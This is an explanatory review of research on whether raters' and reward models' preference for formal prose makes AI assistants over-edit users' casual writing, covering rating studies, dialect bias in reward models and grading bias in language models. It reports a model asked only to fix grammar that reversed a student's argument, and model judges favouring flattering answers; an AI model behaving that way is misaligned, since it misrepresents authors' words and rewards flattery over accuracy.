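# How raters' preferences for tone affect AI edits of users' own writing

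## Editing requests and training on ratings

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained to answer requests in conversation. People ask them to write new text and to correct or improve text they have written themselves. Part of the training uses ratings, in which people, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. If those raters tend to choose polished, professional wording, an assistant may learn to favor it and use it even when editing users' own messages, essays and letters.

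"Better" can mean several things in an edit, and a made-up message helps to keep them apart. Someone types to a friend:

> hey sorry i cant make it tonite, my sisters car broke down again so im driving her too work. might come by after 9 if your still up?

An edit that repairs only the errors gives this:

> Hey, sorry I can't make it tonight, my sister's car broke down again so I'm driving her to work. Might come by after 9 if you're still up?

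A polished rewrite might run:

> Hi! I apologize, but I won't be able to join you this evening. My sister is having car trouble, so I need to drive her to work. I'd be happy to stop by after 9:00 if you're still available.

Both edits fix the spelling, apostrophes and capitals, so they are about equally correct. They differ in register, the variety of language suited to a situation. The repaired message is still a casual note, while the rewrite would suit a client. The rewrite also loses some of the author's voice, the recurring choices of wording, rhythm and stance that make a text recognisably theirs. One message is thin evidence of anyone's voice, but a friend who has received a hundred like it would notice that the run-on sentence and the dropped "I" were gone. The rewrite changes the meaning too. It turns a possibility, "might come by", into an offer, "I'd be happy to stop by", and the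 friend could reasonably wait up because of it. It also drops "again", so the friend no longer learns that the car has broken down before.

These are not always easy to tell apart. A strict copy editor would mark the comma after "tonight" as an error because it joins two complete sentences, but most friends would never notice it. What counts as correct depends partly on the author's register.

### What people ask for

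A transformation task is a request to change a text that the user supplies (the source text), for example by correcting, revising, shortening or translating it. The author is the user whose text the model edits. A fix-only request, such as "correct the grammar", limits the model to fixing errors. An open request, such as "improve this", lets the model decide how much to change. A model that returned the polished message above in response to a fix-only request would be over-editing, or changing more than the request required. The same rewrite is much harder to fault as a response to "improve this".

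Researchers sometimes word fix-only instructions carefully. *CLFEC* (2026), a paper on correcting errors in Chinese professional writing, includes a prompt for factual proofreading whose first principle is minimal editing. The model must keep the length and structure close to the original and leave alone any error it cannot confidently identify. The prompt also includes the instruction "Do not add or delete words merely to make the sentence smoother."

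Ordinary users seldom go to such trouble. The student requests in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) include "Make this sentence better" and "make this longer with better words", though one student did rule out a particular word: "dont say improved, make it like worked or somethin better". Even "proofread" can be a loose term. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) puts 27 requests from 16 participants in a "proofread" category that includes refining and polishing as well as checking. One participant asked for recommendations on "grammar, spelling, punctuation and clarity of thought", which combines specific fixes with an open-ended request. Another asked ChatGPT to make a paragraph sound more professional, so a formal result is what that participant requested.

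Requests only to fix errors may be a small minority. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) sorted what participants in a story-writing experiment asked of an AI tool. Editing (condensing, restructuring, partial changes) made up 38% of requests, drafting 30%, and spelling or grammar checks 3%. The proportions could be quite different for everyday writing, such as an email to a landlord. But if the low share of spelling and grammar checks is even roughly typical, most editing requests give the model discretion over what to change, which makes it hard to distinguish a habit of polishing from an honest attempt to help.

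A narrow editing request doesn't guarantee that a model will preserve the writer's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) observed how people used a model to write essays, then devised five kinds of revision request, ranging from general improvement to minimal edits and grammar fixes. One student draft argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so that "perhaps America is not ready". A model told to fix the grammar wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps". This reversed the comparison and contradicted the essay's own conclusion. The model had also received a human expert's comments on the draft, so its task was less mechanical than fixing grammar alone, but a grammar request doesn't call for reversing a claim.

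Writing accounted for 21.4% of consumer requests to ChatGPT in September 2026, down from 34.1% in July 2024, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), an analysis of data that OpenAI released in October. The best source on how much of this writing is editing is still *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists that used a language model to classify about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Two-thirds of the writing requests in that sample asked ChatGPT to modify text that the user had supplied, and the largest single category was editing or critiquing it.

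If that proportion has held, about one ChatGPT request in seven is now a transformation task. This estimate is rough because OpenAI has since enlarged its monthly sample and restated the earlier months, so the old and new series are not exactly comparable (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). The two-thirds also includes translations and summaries, where users expect new wording. Daily messages rose almost sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, enough for writing requests to have roughly quadrupled while their share shrank. The falling share therefore does not mean that people edit less with AI. OpenAI reported in *From asking to doing* (2026) that ChatGPT had more than a billion users by August 2026.

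These figures exclude company accounts (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026), though one would expect a good deal of editing in offices. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts sent to Microsoft's workplace assistant, M365 Copilot Chat, in one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter were requests to edit text. The broader category of content refinement ranged from 17% of prompts among software and IT staff to 38% in real estate. The sample covers only the chat window, so it misses any editing that people do with Copilot directly in Word or Outlook.

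### How developers train an assistant

Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word over an enormous body of text. The result, called a base model, can continue a passage fluently but does not yet respond to users. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties. Given the message about the sister's car, such a model might well write the friend's reply.

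The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good answers to example requests. This teaches it the form of an answer. In RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, a fully trained assistant, Tülu 3, responds to the same opening words with two tidy sentences about Bush and his terms in office. If the example edits are all in neat professional prose, the model will also learn that register before raters have compared any responses.

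Then developers collect comparisons. A rater sees a request and two answers generated by a model, and picks the better one. Many such choices make up the preference data. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators chose answers based on helpfulness and safety. On an editing request, the rater can read the source text and both edits, but is usually not the author. Such a rater cannot know whether "again" mattered or whether the friend would find "I apologize" odd, and may judge the two versions simply as pieces of writing.

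Raters cannot judge every answer a model gives, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in their place. They adjust it until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. A simple comparison records which answer a rater chose but not why. Suppose that raters choose formal edits slightly more often than casual ones, perhaps because the formal edits also contain fewer mistakes. The reward model can then learn to give formal edits higher scores, whatever the raters' reasons were.

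The last of these stages is preference tuning. Developers adjust the assistant so that, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, preferred answers become more probable and unfavoured ones less so. They usually use the reward model to score answers, though some methods learn directly from the pairs. Developers may also repeat the cycle several times. Meta's team collected new comparisons from the latest version of its model before each round of tuning, because a reward model becomes less accurate on kinds of output it has not seen. Raters can choose only among answers that the current model produces, so if both candidate edits are polished, they cannot choose a plain one.

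Preference tuning is a suspected cause of an assistant's formal tone because, as Lambert describes it, it is largely a matter of style and of "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify", with a smaller gain in ability. But developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and the whole sequence of training shapes how an assistant writes. The stage responsible for a formal tone therefore cannot be identified from the finished model's tone alone.

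### The four links

The worry about raters and editing is really a chain of four claims, and each needs evidence of its own.

1. Raters favour a register. To show this, researchers have to offer raters pairs of answers with the same content and different registers. Ordinary preference data is weaker evidence, since a formal answer may also be longer or more accurate, and the rater may have chosen it for that.
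2. Reward models learn the preference. Researchers can test this without any human raters, by scoring one piece of content in two registers. A gap in the scores establishes that the reward model responds to register. Tracing the gap back to raters takes the preference data as well.
3. Training makes the preference a habit. This calls for versions of one model from before and after preference tuning, and a separate measurement after supervised fine-tuning, when the example answers may already have set the tone.
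4. The habit appears in edits where nobody asked for it. Here the test is a fix-only request on an informal source text, with a count of the changes that go beyond the errors. Edits of the same text by people make a useful baseline, because human editors also change things they could have left alone. The norm in copy editing, as Abdulhai and colleagues summarise it, is to make small, targeted changes that leave the author's voice in place.

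A model might make casual messages more formal when editing them even if raters' preferences had no influence. It might do so because most of the prose in its original training text was formal, or because it rewrites the whole text instead of correcting single errors. Even frequent over-editing by a commercial assistant is therefore weak evidence about raters. A direct test would tune two copies of one model on preference data that differ only in whether the formal answer wins, then give both copies the same misspelled messages and the same instruction to fix the errors. No published experiment appears to have done this, and the existing evidence covers each link between ratings and edits separately.

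## What raters reward in tone and style

The first question is whether raters comparing two answers tend to choose the one that sounds more professional. Researchers have mostly studied related traits, such as vocabulary, jargon, length and formatting, which are easier to define and count than a professional tone. The experiment whose conditions most resemble commercial rating is about vocabulary.

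### Typical AI words

Soon after language models came into wide use, readers noticed that the models overused certain words, such as "delve", "intricate" and "realm". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether raters were responsible. They began with two versions of Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. One was the base model, and the other was the Instruct version, which Meta had trained as an assistant, partly on preference data. They took 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, before AI writing was common, and had both models continue from the first half of each. Each model produced more than two million words.

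Some words were far more common in the Instruct model's continuations than in the base model's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 occurrences per million words to 124.9, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2. "Nuanced" rose the most, by more than 8,000%, but that figure is unreliable because the base model had used the word only once or twice. Some increases were accidental, such as that of "radar", which rose because a few abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct model stayed on topic. Still, the Instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors had in the real second halves.

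Juzek and Ward then scored each text by dividing every word's percentage rise by 1,000 and adding up the results. "Revolutionize", up 1,160%, adds 1.16 each time it occurs, while "of", up 2%, adds 0.002.

Next they needed pairs of texts that differed in these words and in little else. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts of about 100 words from each set of keywords. Juzek and Ward discarded abstracts that were too long or too short, and those that contained any of 21 words, such as "delve", that had already provoked a backlash. For each topic they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one, and they kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps in score. The high-scoring abstracts had an average score of 7.2 and an average length of 105 words, compared with 1.7 and 104 words for the low-scoring ones.

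Technology companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people online, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. They asked each person to judge 20 pairs of abstracts and a few test items. In the 4,039 ratings that remained after exclusions, raters chose the abstract with many typical AI words 52.4% of the time.

On a chi-square test, a gap of this size is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01), but the test treats every rating as independent, and each remaining rater supplied about 19. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between raters and between pairs. It gives the same estimate, 0.524, with a z-value of 33.2, but this measures the distance from zero rather than from 0.5, which is the relevant comparison. The z-value implies a standard error of about 0.016 and so a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 55%, which includes an even split.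 The preference may well be real, and the theory only needs it to be slight, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published p-values suggest.

Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8% of their participants, mostly because they missed instructions in the middle of a text to click a particular button. They cite similar rates in earlier online studies. It is hard to judge how these exclusions affected the result. People who click at random pull any preference towards 50%, so removing them should make the measurement more accurate. But such checks also remove people who skim, and Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. If commercial raters skim, the experiment may have excluded some of the participants who most resembled them.

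When the high-scoring abstract in a pair contained "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% in the remaining pairs. These pairs also had unusually wide score gaps, because a single "nuanced" adds 8.3 to a text's score, more than the average total for the high-scoring group. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and they tentatively suggest that the word stuck out. If they are right, this vocabulary helps a text only when raters don't notice it.

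The two Llama models differ in more than preference tuning, because Meta also trained the Instruct version on example answers, tool use and safety. Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that this other training causes word overuse. But the example answers could have taught the model some of these words, so the origin of the word list is uncertain. This uncertainty matters less for the ratings, which test whether people prefer the words regardless of where the model learned them.

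The more serious limit for editing is genre, because every text in the experiment was formal academic prose. The same trained model also wrote both texts in each pair. If someone prefers "underscores" to "shows" in a medical abstract, we can't infer whether they would want a message to a friend to begin with "I apologize".

### Jargon, padding and lists

Heavier technical language gets a very different reception. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five traits of AI answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. To isolate a trait, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add it, then rewrite the result to remove it. A language model changes other things whenever it rewrites a text, so they compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, hoping to cancel out most of those side effects. In one example, the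 plain version of an answer credits exercise with healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the jargon version says it facilitates "hemodynamic homeostasis".

For each trait, the researchers collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and took the majority. The judges were fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain, except for vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge. Excluding ties and evenly split votes, people preferred the jargon version in 21% of pairs and the padded version in 34%.

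Bharadwaj and colleagues also ran the same pairs through four reward models, which gives some evidence on the second link. The reward models scored the jargon version higher in 47.5% of pairs and the padded version higher in 60.1%. People clearly disliked jargon, but the reward models were split almost evenly on it and disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. Unlike the human judges, they also tended to score vague answers above specific ones. People and reward models agreed much more on lists, which both strongly favoured. People were split about evenly on flattery, and the reward models' scores were similar. But three commercial models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85% of cases, which is a risk for developers who use models in place of human raters.

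To find out where these tendencies came from, the researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, the answer with the list won 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In the matched pairs, the five traits had a slightly negative correlation with human choices (−0.12 on average) but a positive one with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36).

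Answers with more jargon win slightly more often than they lose in ordinary preference data, but lose about four times out of five when the rest of the answer stays the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon is more conspicuous in isolation, whereas in ordinary data it appears alongside other qualities. An answer that uses the correct medical terms may come from a better-informed model. Even if raters were rewarding the knowledge, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward the terms.

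None of this is direct evidence about a professional tone. A courteous business email may contain no jargon, and a term like "hemodynamic homeostasis" would be out of place in most offices.

### Votes on public comparison sites

Much larger collections of judgments come from websites where anyone can enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The best known is Chatbot Arena, from the research group LMSYS. Its rankings rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and derives the odds of a win from the difference between two strengths. For LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group added style to the equation:

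log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + (weight of style × difference in style)

The style terms covered length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Each difference is relative to the total for the two answers, so 20 extra words count for more when the answers are short. The strengths then estimate how the models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting.

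The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold type. LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational and that longer answers may also be better, for instance because they explain their reasoning. The adjustment covers only length and formatting, so any effect of wording, including register, is still counted as part of a model's "strength".

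In a more recent set of votes, however, longer answers won slightly less often than shorter ones after adjusting for each model's overall strength (an odds ratio of 0.96, where 1 would mean no effect). Answers that did more to achieve the user's goal won more often (1.28), and flattering answers had a small advantage (1.12). These results come from *The State of HUMAINE*, a report by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. The report covers 50,769 decisive votes by members of the public in Britain and the United States, up to June 2026.

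This fits the experiments of Bharadwaj and colleagues better than it fits the old arena rankings. A long answer can win because it contains more information, but padding alone seems to do little to help it win. Prolific reaches a similar conclusion from comments in which participants praised thoroughness and complained about walls of text, sometimes when describing the same models.

The report also contains some of the best evidence that raters do not generally prefer professional prose. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, finished in the bottom half of the preference ranking even though their individual answers scored highly for helpfulness and completeness. Prolific attributes this to their "careful and clinical" manner. Participants described some of the models that won on style as "more like a person". The evidence about formality is indirect, because a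 language model scored the traits in this analysis and the reported results do not include formality. But if raters reliably rewarded formality, we would not expect them to mark down a clinical manner.

Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe a French government service that had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of its data in French. They warn that answers may win because they are longer, sound more confident or conversational, or use more emojis, and that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully. They did not measure any of these effects, although the published votes would allow others to try. Two of the suspected advantages, a conversational tone and emojis, are informal.

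Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found hardly any stylistic preference in an older Anthropic collection of about 169,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The chosen answers were on average 16 characters longer, or about three words. Being chosen had almost no correlation with positive sentiment (0.017) or markers of politeness (−0.007). Small effects can still add up, and when Oprea and Bâra gave their best reward model four extra measurements (length, toxicity, refusal to answer, and similarity to the request), it ranked 83% of pairs correctly, up from 72%. Toxicity contributed the most, and none of the four measures register.

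These figures are evidence against the claim that raters everywhere reward courtesy. They are weaker evidence about formality, which Oprea and Bâra did not test. "Please" and "thank you" often appear in casual sentences and can be absent from formal ones. The few conversations that Oprea and Bâra reproduce are informal on both sides (one rejected reply opens with "OK, let's see"). If these are typical of the collection, its raters rarely had a formal answer to choose.

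### What raters are asked to judge

Instructions could tell raters either to reward a professional tone or to disregard it. Juzek and Ward complain that the major technology companies obscure how they collect feedback. Researchers are more open about their instructions, and the studies described here mostly leave tone to the individual rater. Juzek and Ward asked people which abstract they preferred overall. Bharadwaj and colleagues told participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the answers and to justify their choices in detail, but did not mention tone. Under Meta's criteria for Llama 2, a rater could reasonably decide either way on whether a courteous manner was part of helpfulness.

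Prolific asks about communication style separately from task performance, the flow of the interaction, and trust. But a single factor accounts for 65% of the variation across the five ratings that each participant gives, so people who prefer an answer tend to prefer it on every count. A high rating for style may therefore mean little more than that the participant liked the answer.

Another approach is to ask raters to explain their choices. The annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human comparisons, wrote a reason for each choice, and the researchers sorted the reasons by keyword, counting "accurate", for example, as a sign of correctness. The guidelines limited annotators to a sentence or two, and the reasons average 215 characters, compared with 483 in an earlier collection without that limit. Such short notes leave little room for tone, and raters would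 not mention it if it had swayed them without their noticing.

Readers sometimes mention professionalism unprompted. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), participants who did not know that AI was involved said they preferred AI-written fact-checks partly for their "professional vibe" and calm, unemotional tone. The professional vibe was only partly about tone. It also included references to reputable sources and claims checked against several organisations, while some of the human articles relied on social media posts, so someone who calls an answer "professional" may be praising its evidence.

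An editing request also raises the question of whether the text still sounds like the person who will send it. Neither Juzek and Ward nor Bharadwaj and colleagues had any reason to ask their raters this.

### Trained writers and general readers

Judgments of writing quality also depend heavily on who is reading. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers with a college education compared passages by people with passages by AI. When the models had only a prompt, the trained readers chose the human passage as better written by odds of almost eight to one, while the general readers leaned towards the AI passage by odds of 1.82 to one.

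The general readers also disagreed among themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their figure for writing quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. Their overall preference is therefore an average over people with quite different tastes. A reward model trained on their votes would learn that average, and it would learn something different from the trained readers' votes. Literary passages are very different from emails, but the result shows that a developer's choice of raters can reverse which prose is judged better.

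*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) comes closer to editing, because its raters compared scientific texts with versions that a model had been asked to improve. They generally preferred the model's versions, especially for clarity and excitement, but for many texts they preferred the original or had no clear preference. On trustworthiness and authenticity, some raters strongly favoured the human version and others the model's. The prompts often asked explicitly for clarity, so the preference on clarity may reflect how well the model followed instructions as much as whether raters liked its style.

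Labels saying how a text was produced can also create a preference that the text alone does not. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants chose AI-edited research abstracts 45% of the time, and human-written and fully AI-generated ones 27 to 28% of the time each. This preference came almost entirely from participants who knew how each abstract had been produced, 55% of whom chose the edited one. Those who had to guess showed no significant preference. The informed participants may have liked the idea of AI-edited human work more than the edits themselves.

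Evaluators in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) preferred model-written responses to human ones in 66% of trials. But the models' responses were also more clearly suited to their intended goals, so the evaluators may have been rewarding tact rather than formality. The two are harder to tell apart in a business letter than in a message between friends.

### Formality itself

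One study, *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), measures formality in preference data. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, read pairs of answers from existing collections and mark which answer used more formal language. They then compared these marks with the raters' choices. Their measure, strength, multiplies the agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which one answer was marked as more formal. As they calculate it, this equals the share of all pairs in which the rater chose the more formal answer, minus the share in which the rater chose the less formal one.

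The clearest results come from MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 pairs. Two experts, two non-experts and the model GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair. The human judges came from larger pools, and each judged only some of the pairs.

| Trait of the answer | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
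| More formal language | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.17 |

Among experts, the more formal answer won 10 or 11 more pairs out of every 100 than it lost, which would be about 55 wins to 45 losses if one answer were more formal in every pair. The effect is modest, a third the size of the effect of length, but it appears in every group of raters and is strongest for the AI model used as a rater. Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI judges, and to a lesser extent non-experts, may follow simpler rules of thumb.

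Other collections are less consistent. In PRISM, whose conversations cover controversial subjects, raters favoured more polite and less casual language. *HumT DumT* (2025) likewise found that people tend to prefer answers with a less human-like tone, which is similar to a formal one. This held on topics from life advice to coding, although greetings were an exception. But in a sample of 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, formality was not among the five traits that voters favoured most. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that appeared on that site in spring 2025, which Meta may have chosen to win votes, was also less formal and far more enthusiastic than the version released to the public.

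A preference for formal language has been measured directly in at least one large collection, but only as a correlation. Findeis and colleagues note that raters may never have intended to encourage a trait that their choices happen to favour. Such correlations can mislead. Answers with more jargon also won slightly more than half the time in ordinary data, but they lost heavily in matched pairs. In MultiPref, the preferred answers were longer and more structured as well as more formal, and the table cannot separate the effects of these traits.

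None of the experiments described here asked raters to compare casual and formal versions of the same answer, or a light and a formal edit of someone's casual message. The second comparison matters most for editing. For now, the evidence for the first link is a modest correlation with formality and experiments on related traits, whose results do not all agree.

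## How reward models score dialect and informal writing

To test a reward model for a preference between registers, researchers write one message in two varieties of language, have the model score each version as an answer to the same request, and subtract:

gap = score of the formal version − score of the casual version

The polished edit of the message about the sister's car would not do as the formal version, because it also changes the meaning. A fairer partner for the repaired message would be:

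> I am sorry, but I cannot join you tonight. My sister's car has broken down again, so I am driving her to work. I might come by after 9 if you are still awake.

A single pair of texts is weak evidence, so researchers average the score gap over hundreds or thousands of pairs. Reward models also use different scales, so a half-point gap can be large for one model and trivial for another. To compare models, researchers divide the average gap by a standard deviation. The result is Cohen's d, for which 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

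Writing the second version by hand is slow, so researchers often use fixed rules or another language model. Fixed rules are applied even where they don't suit the sentence, and can produce text that nobody would write. A language model can change the content too, and its rewrite carries traces of its own style, which the reward model may score higher. With either method, a low score could be due to flaws in the rewrite rather than its register.

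Most of these tests vary dialect, not formality. A dialect is shared by a group of speakers, who write more or less formally in it depending on the situation. But a penalty on either a dialect or informal writing could affect edits in much the same way, by giving a higher score to a version that moves away from the author's own language.

### African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. AAL has its own grammar and pronunciation. For example, a speaker can leave out "is", as in "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The researchers compared AAL with what they call White Mainstream English, better known as Standard American English.

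They mainly used RewardBench, a collection of requests that each come with a better and a worse answer. They removed the programming examples and converted the remaining 1,843 into AAL with two sets of rules. One set changes the grammar, and AAL speakers had found each of its ten rules accurate at least 91% of the time. The other changes spelling to reflect pronunciation. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated its output on social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

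The researchers first translated the request and both answers into the dialect, then checked how often each reward model still gave the better answer the higher score. All 17 models did so less often, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. A uniform penalty on the dialect would have lowered both answers' scores equally, so it could not have caused the drop. The models seem to be worse at telling good answers from bad ones when the text is in the dialect.

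Some of these mistakes may come from the translation, though. In one example, the request was for a partner's iPhone PIN, and the two answers were a polite refusal and "1234". One reward model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English but "1234" higher after translation. The translation rules left "1234" unchanged but filled the refusal with phrases like "deh owner of deh device". The two answers were no longer in the same variety, and the odd spelling may have lowered the refusal's score.

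A more direct test of preference compares each answer with its translation. Every model scored the mainstream version higher on average (d between 0.44 and 1.03). On its own, this would be strong evidence that reward models penalise the dialect.

Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. Most were tweets in AAL with a mainstream rewrite, and the rest came from other online sources and transcribed speech. The pattern did not hold on these pairs. Six models scored the mainstream version higher and 11 scored the AAL version higher, although two of those 11 differences were not significant. Effect sizes ranged from 0.34 in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of AAL.

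The largest reversals come from one kind of model. Five of the 17 are assistants trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from raters' choices without a separate reward model. Researchers can still derive a score from such an assistant by checking how much its training raised or lowered the probability of a text:

score = log (probability after DPO ÷ probability before DPO)

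The three models that leaned most strongly towards AAL, with effect sizes of 0.44 to 0.65, were all DPO models. Of the 12 separately trained reward models, seven leaned towards AAL and five towards mainstream English, and the average effect was close to zero.

It is hard to know which set of pairs to trust. The human-written texts were not written in answer to requests, so Mire and colleagues scored each one after an empty request. Reward models learn from requests paired with answers, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect of leaving out the request is unclear. Tweets in any dialect are also unlike the answers an assistant usually gives.

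The translated pairs have the right format, but their dialect is doubtful. One translated refusal contains "divusity" for "diversity" and "eat otha" for "each other", which look more like translation errors than spellings a person would use. The researchers also used a classifier built from tweets to estimate how closely a text resembles AAL. Translation raised the answers' average score only from about 0.06 to 0.10, while the human-written AAL texts scored 0.39. The classifier may be unreliable on long, formal answers. Still, authentic AAL lost fewer points than the weak imitation, which one would not expect if the dialect itself were the problem.

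Among the human-written texts, nine of the 17 models tended to give lower scores to those the classifier rated as closer to AAL, while the other eight tended to give them higher scores. However, these correlations compare tweets on different subjects.

In their last experiment, Mire and colleagues varied the language of the request as well as that of the answer. No reward model favoured AAL answers, even when the request was also in AAL. Mainstream answers scored 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations higher when the request had been translated into AAL, and 0.39 to 0.96 higher when it was in mainstream English. The average gap across models was 0.57 for AAL requests and 0.62 for mainstream ones, so the user's dialect made little difference. The AAL answers were the same machine translations, and the garbling may account for part of this gap too.

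It isn't clear that an assistant should use a user's dialect in its own replies. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language (AAL) rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used standard English. Ignoring the user's dialect is a bigger problem in an edit, because the user will send the result as their own words.

The experiments also don't show how much raters influenced the scores. In the public preference data that Mire and colleagues could trace, texts averaged between 0.05 and 0.08 on the AAL classifier, about the same as the untranslated answers. Raters almost never saw the dialect, so they can hardly have marked it down. The reward models may score it low because their training data contained so little of it, or because they generalize from raters' preference for tidy writing in other texts.

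### Newer reward models

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found much smaller effects in ten newer reward models. It used 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both standard English and AAL. Unlike Mire and colleagues, Yang changed only the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. Eight of the ten models scored the two versions significantly differently, but the effects were small (d of at most 0.25) and their direction depended on the subject. Standard-English questions led to higher scores on algorithm problems and lower scores on logic and planning problems.

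Even closely related models differed. One reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards standard English, while another from the same institute, built on the Instruct version, leaned towards AAL. It is hard to see a stable preference in these results, but the answers never changed, so the design could not detect a preference for mainstream answers.

Yang also used reward models to score single words and word fragments as answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words and fragments that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher on average than those that appeared only in standard texts, such as "regardless". Neither example is a sensible answer, so we can infer little about how the models score whole messages. But the result is some evidence against the idea that reward models just penalise a list of dialect words.

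Another possible explanation is that the dialect is harder for language models to predict. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. On the human-written tweets, the AAL version typically had 2.9 times the perplexity of its standard rewrite. Replacing 5% of the characters in the standard text at random raised perplexity by a factor of 2.3. Developers usually build a reward model on a language model of this kind, so it could plausibly give improbable text a lower score. If so, random typos would also lower the score, so a fair test of dialect should include a misspelled standard version for comparison. Neither Mire and colleagues nor Yang reports one for their reward scores.

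Results from other languages suggest that predictability is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the language models it tested favoured an English answer over one in another language when the question was in English. When one model compared English with Chinese, its choices correlated only modestly with the predictability of the answers (about −0.3 to −0.4), and English kept an advantage when predictability was equal. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found a bias against dialect writers regardless of topic, but it tested judgments about the writers rather than scores for their texts.

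Reward models take some account of register when the request specifies it. *RMGAP* (2026), a set of tests, pairs replies in different styles with requests that call for each style. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits a terse, formal reply, while a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop suits a casual, wordy one. Three reward models from the Skywork family averaged between 65% and 70%. These models are far from reliable, but one that favoured formal replies to every request would presumably have done worse.

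### Language models as raters

If the language models that stand in for human raters favour polished prose, the preference enters the data before anyone trains a reward model.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) found the clearest penalty for informal writing in a small study of automated grading, *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then made three altered versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in casual language and one with non-native phrasing. A casual maths answer begins "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded everything on a ten-point scale, with instructions not to penalise errors, informality or style.

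The Llama and Qwen graders mostly followed their instructions in maths and programming. In essays, casual language lowered the scores Llama gave by 1.90 points and Qwen's by 1.20, while grammar errors lowered them by only 0.60 and 0.30. If such a grader compared edits of a casual, misspelled essay, an edit that made it formal could gain several times as many points as one that corrected its mistakes.

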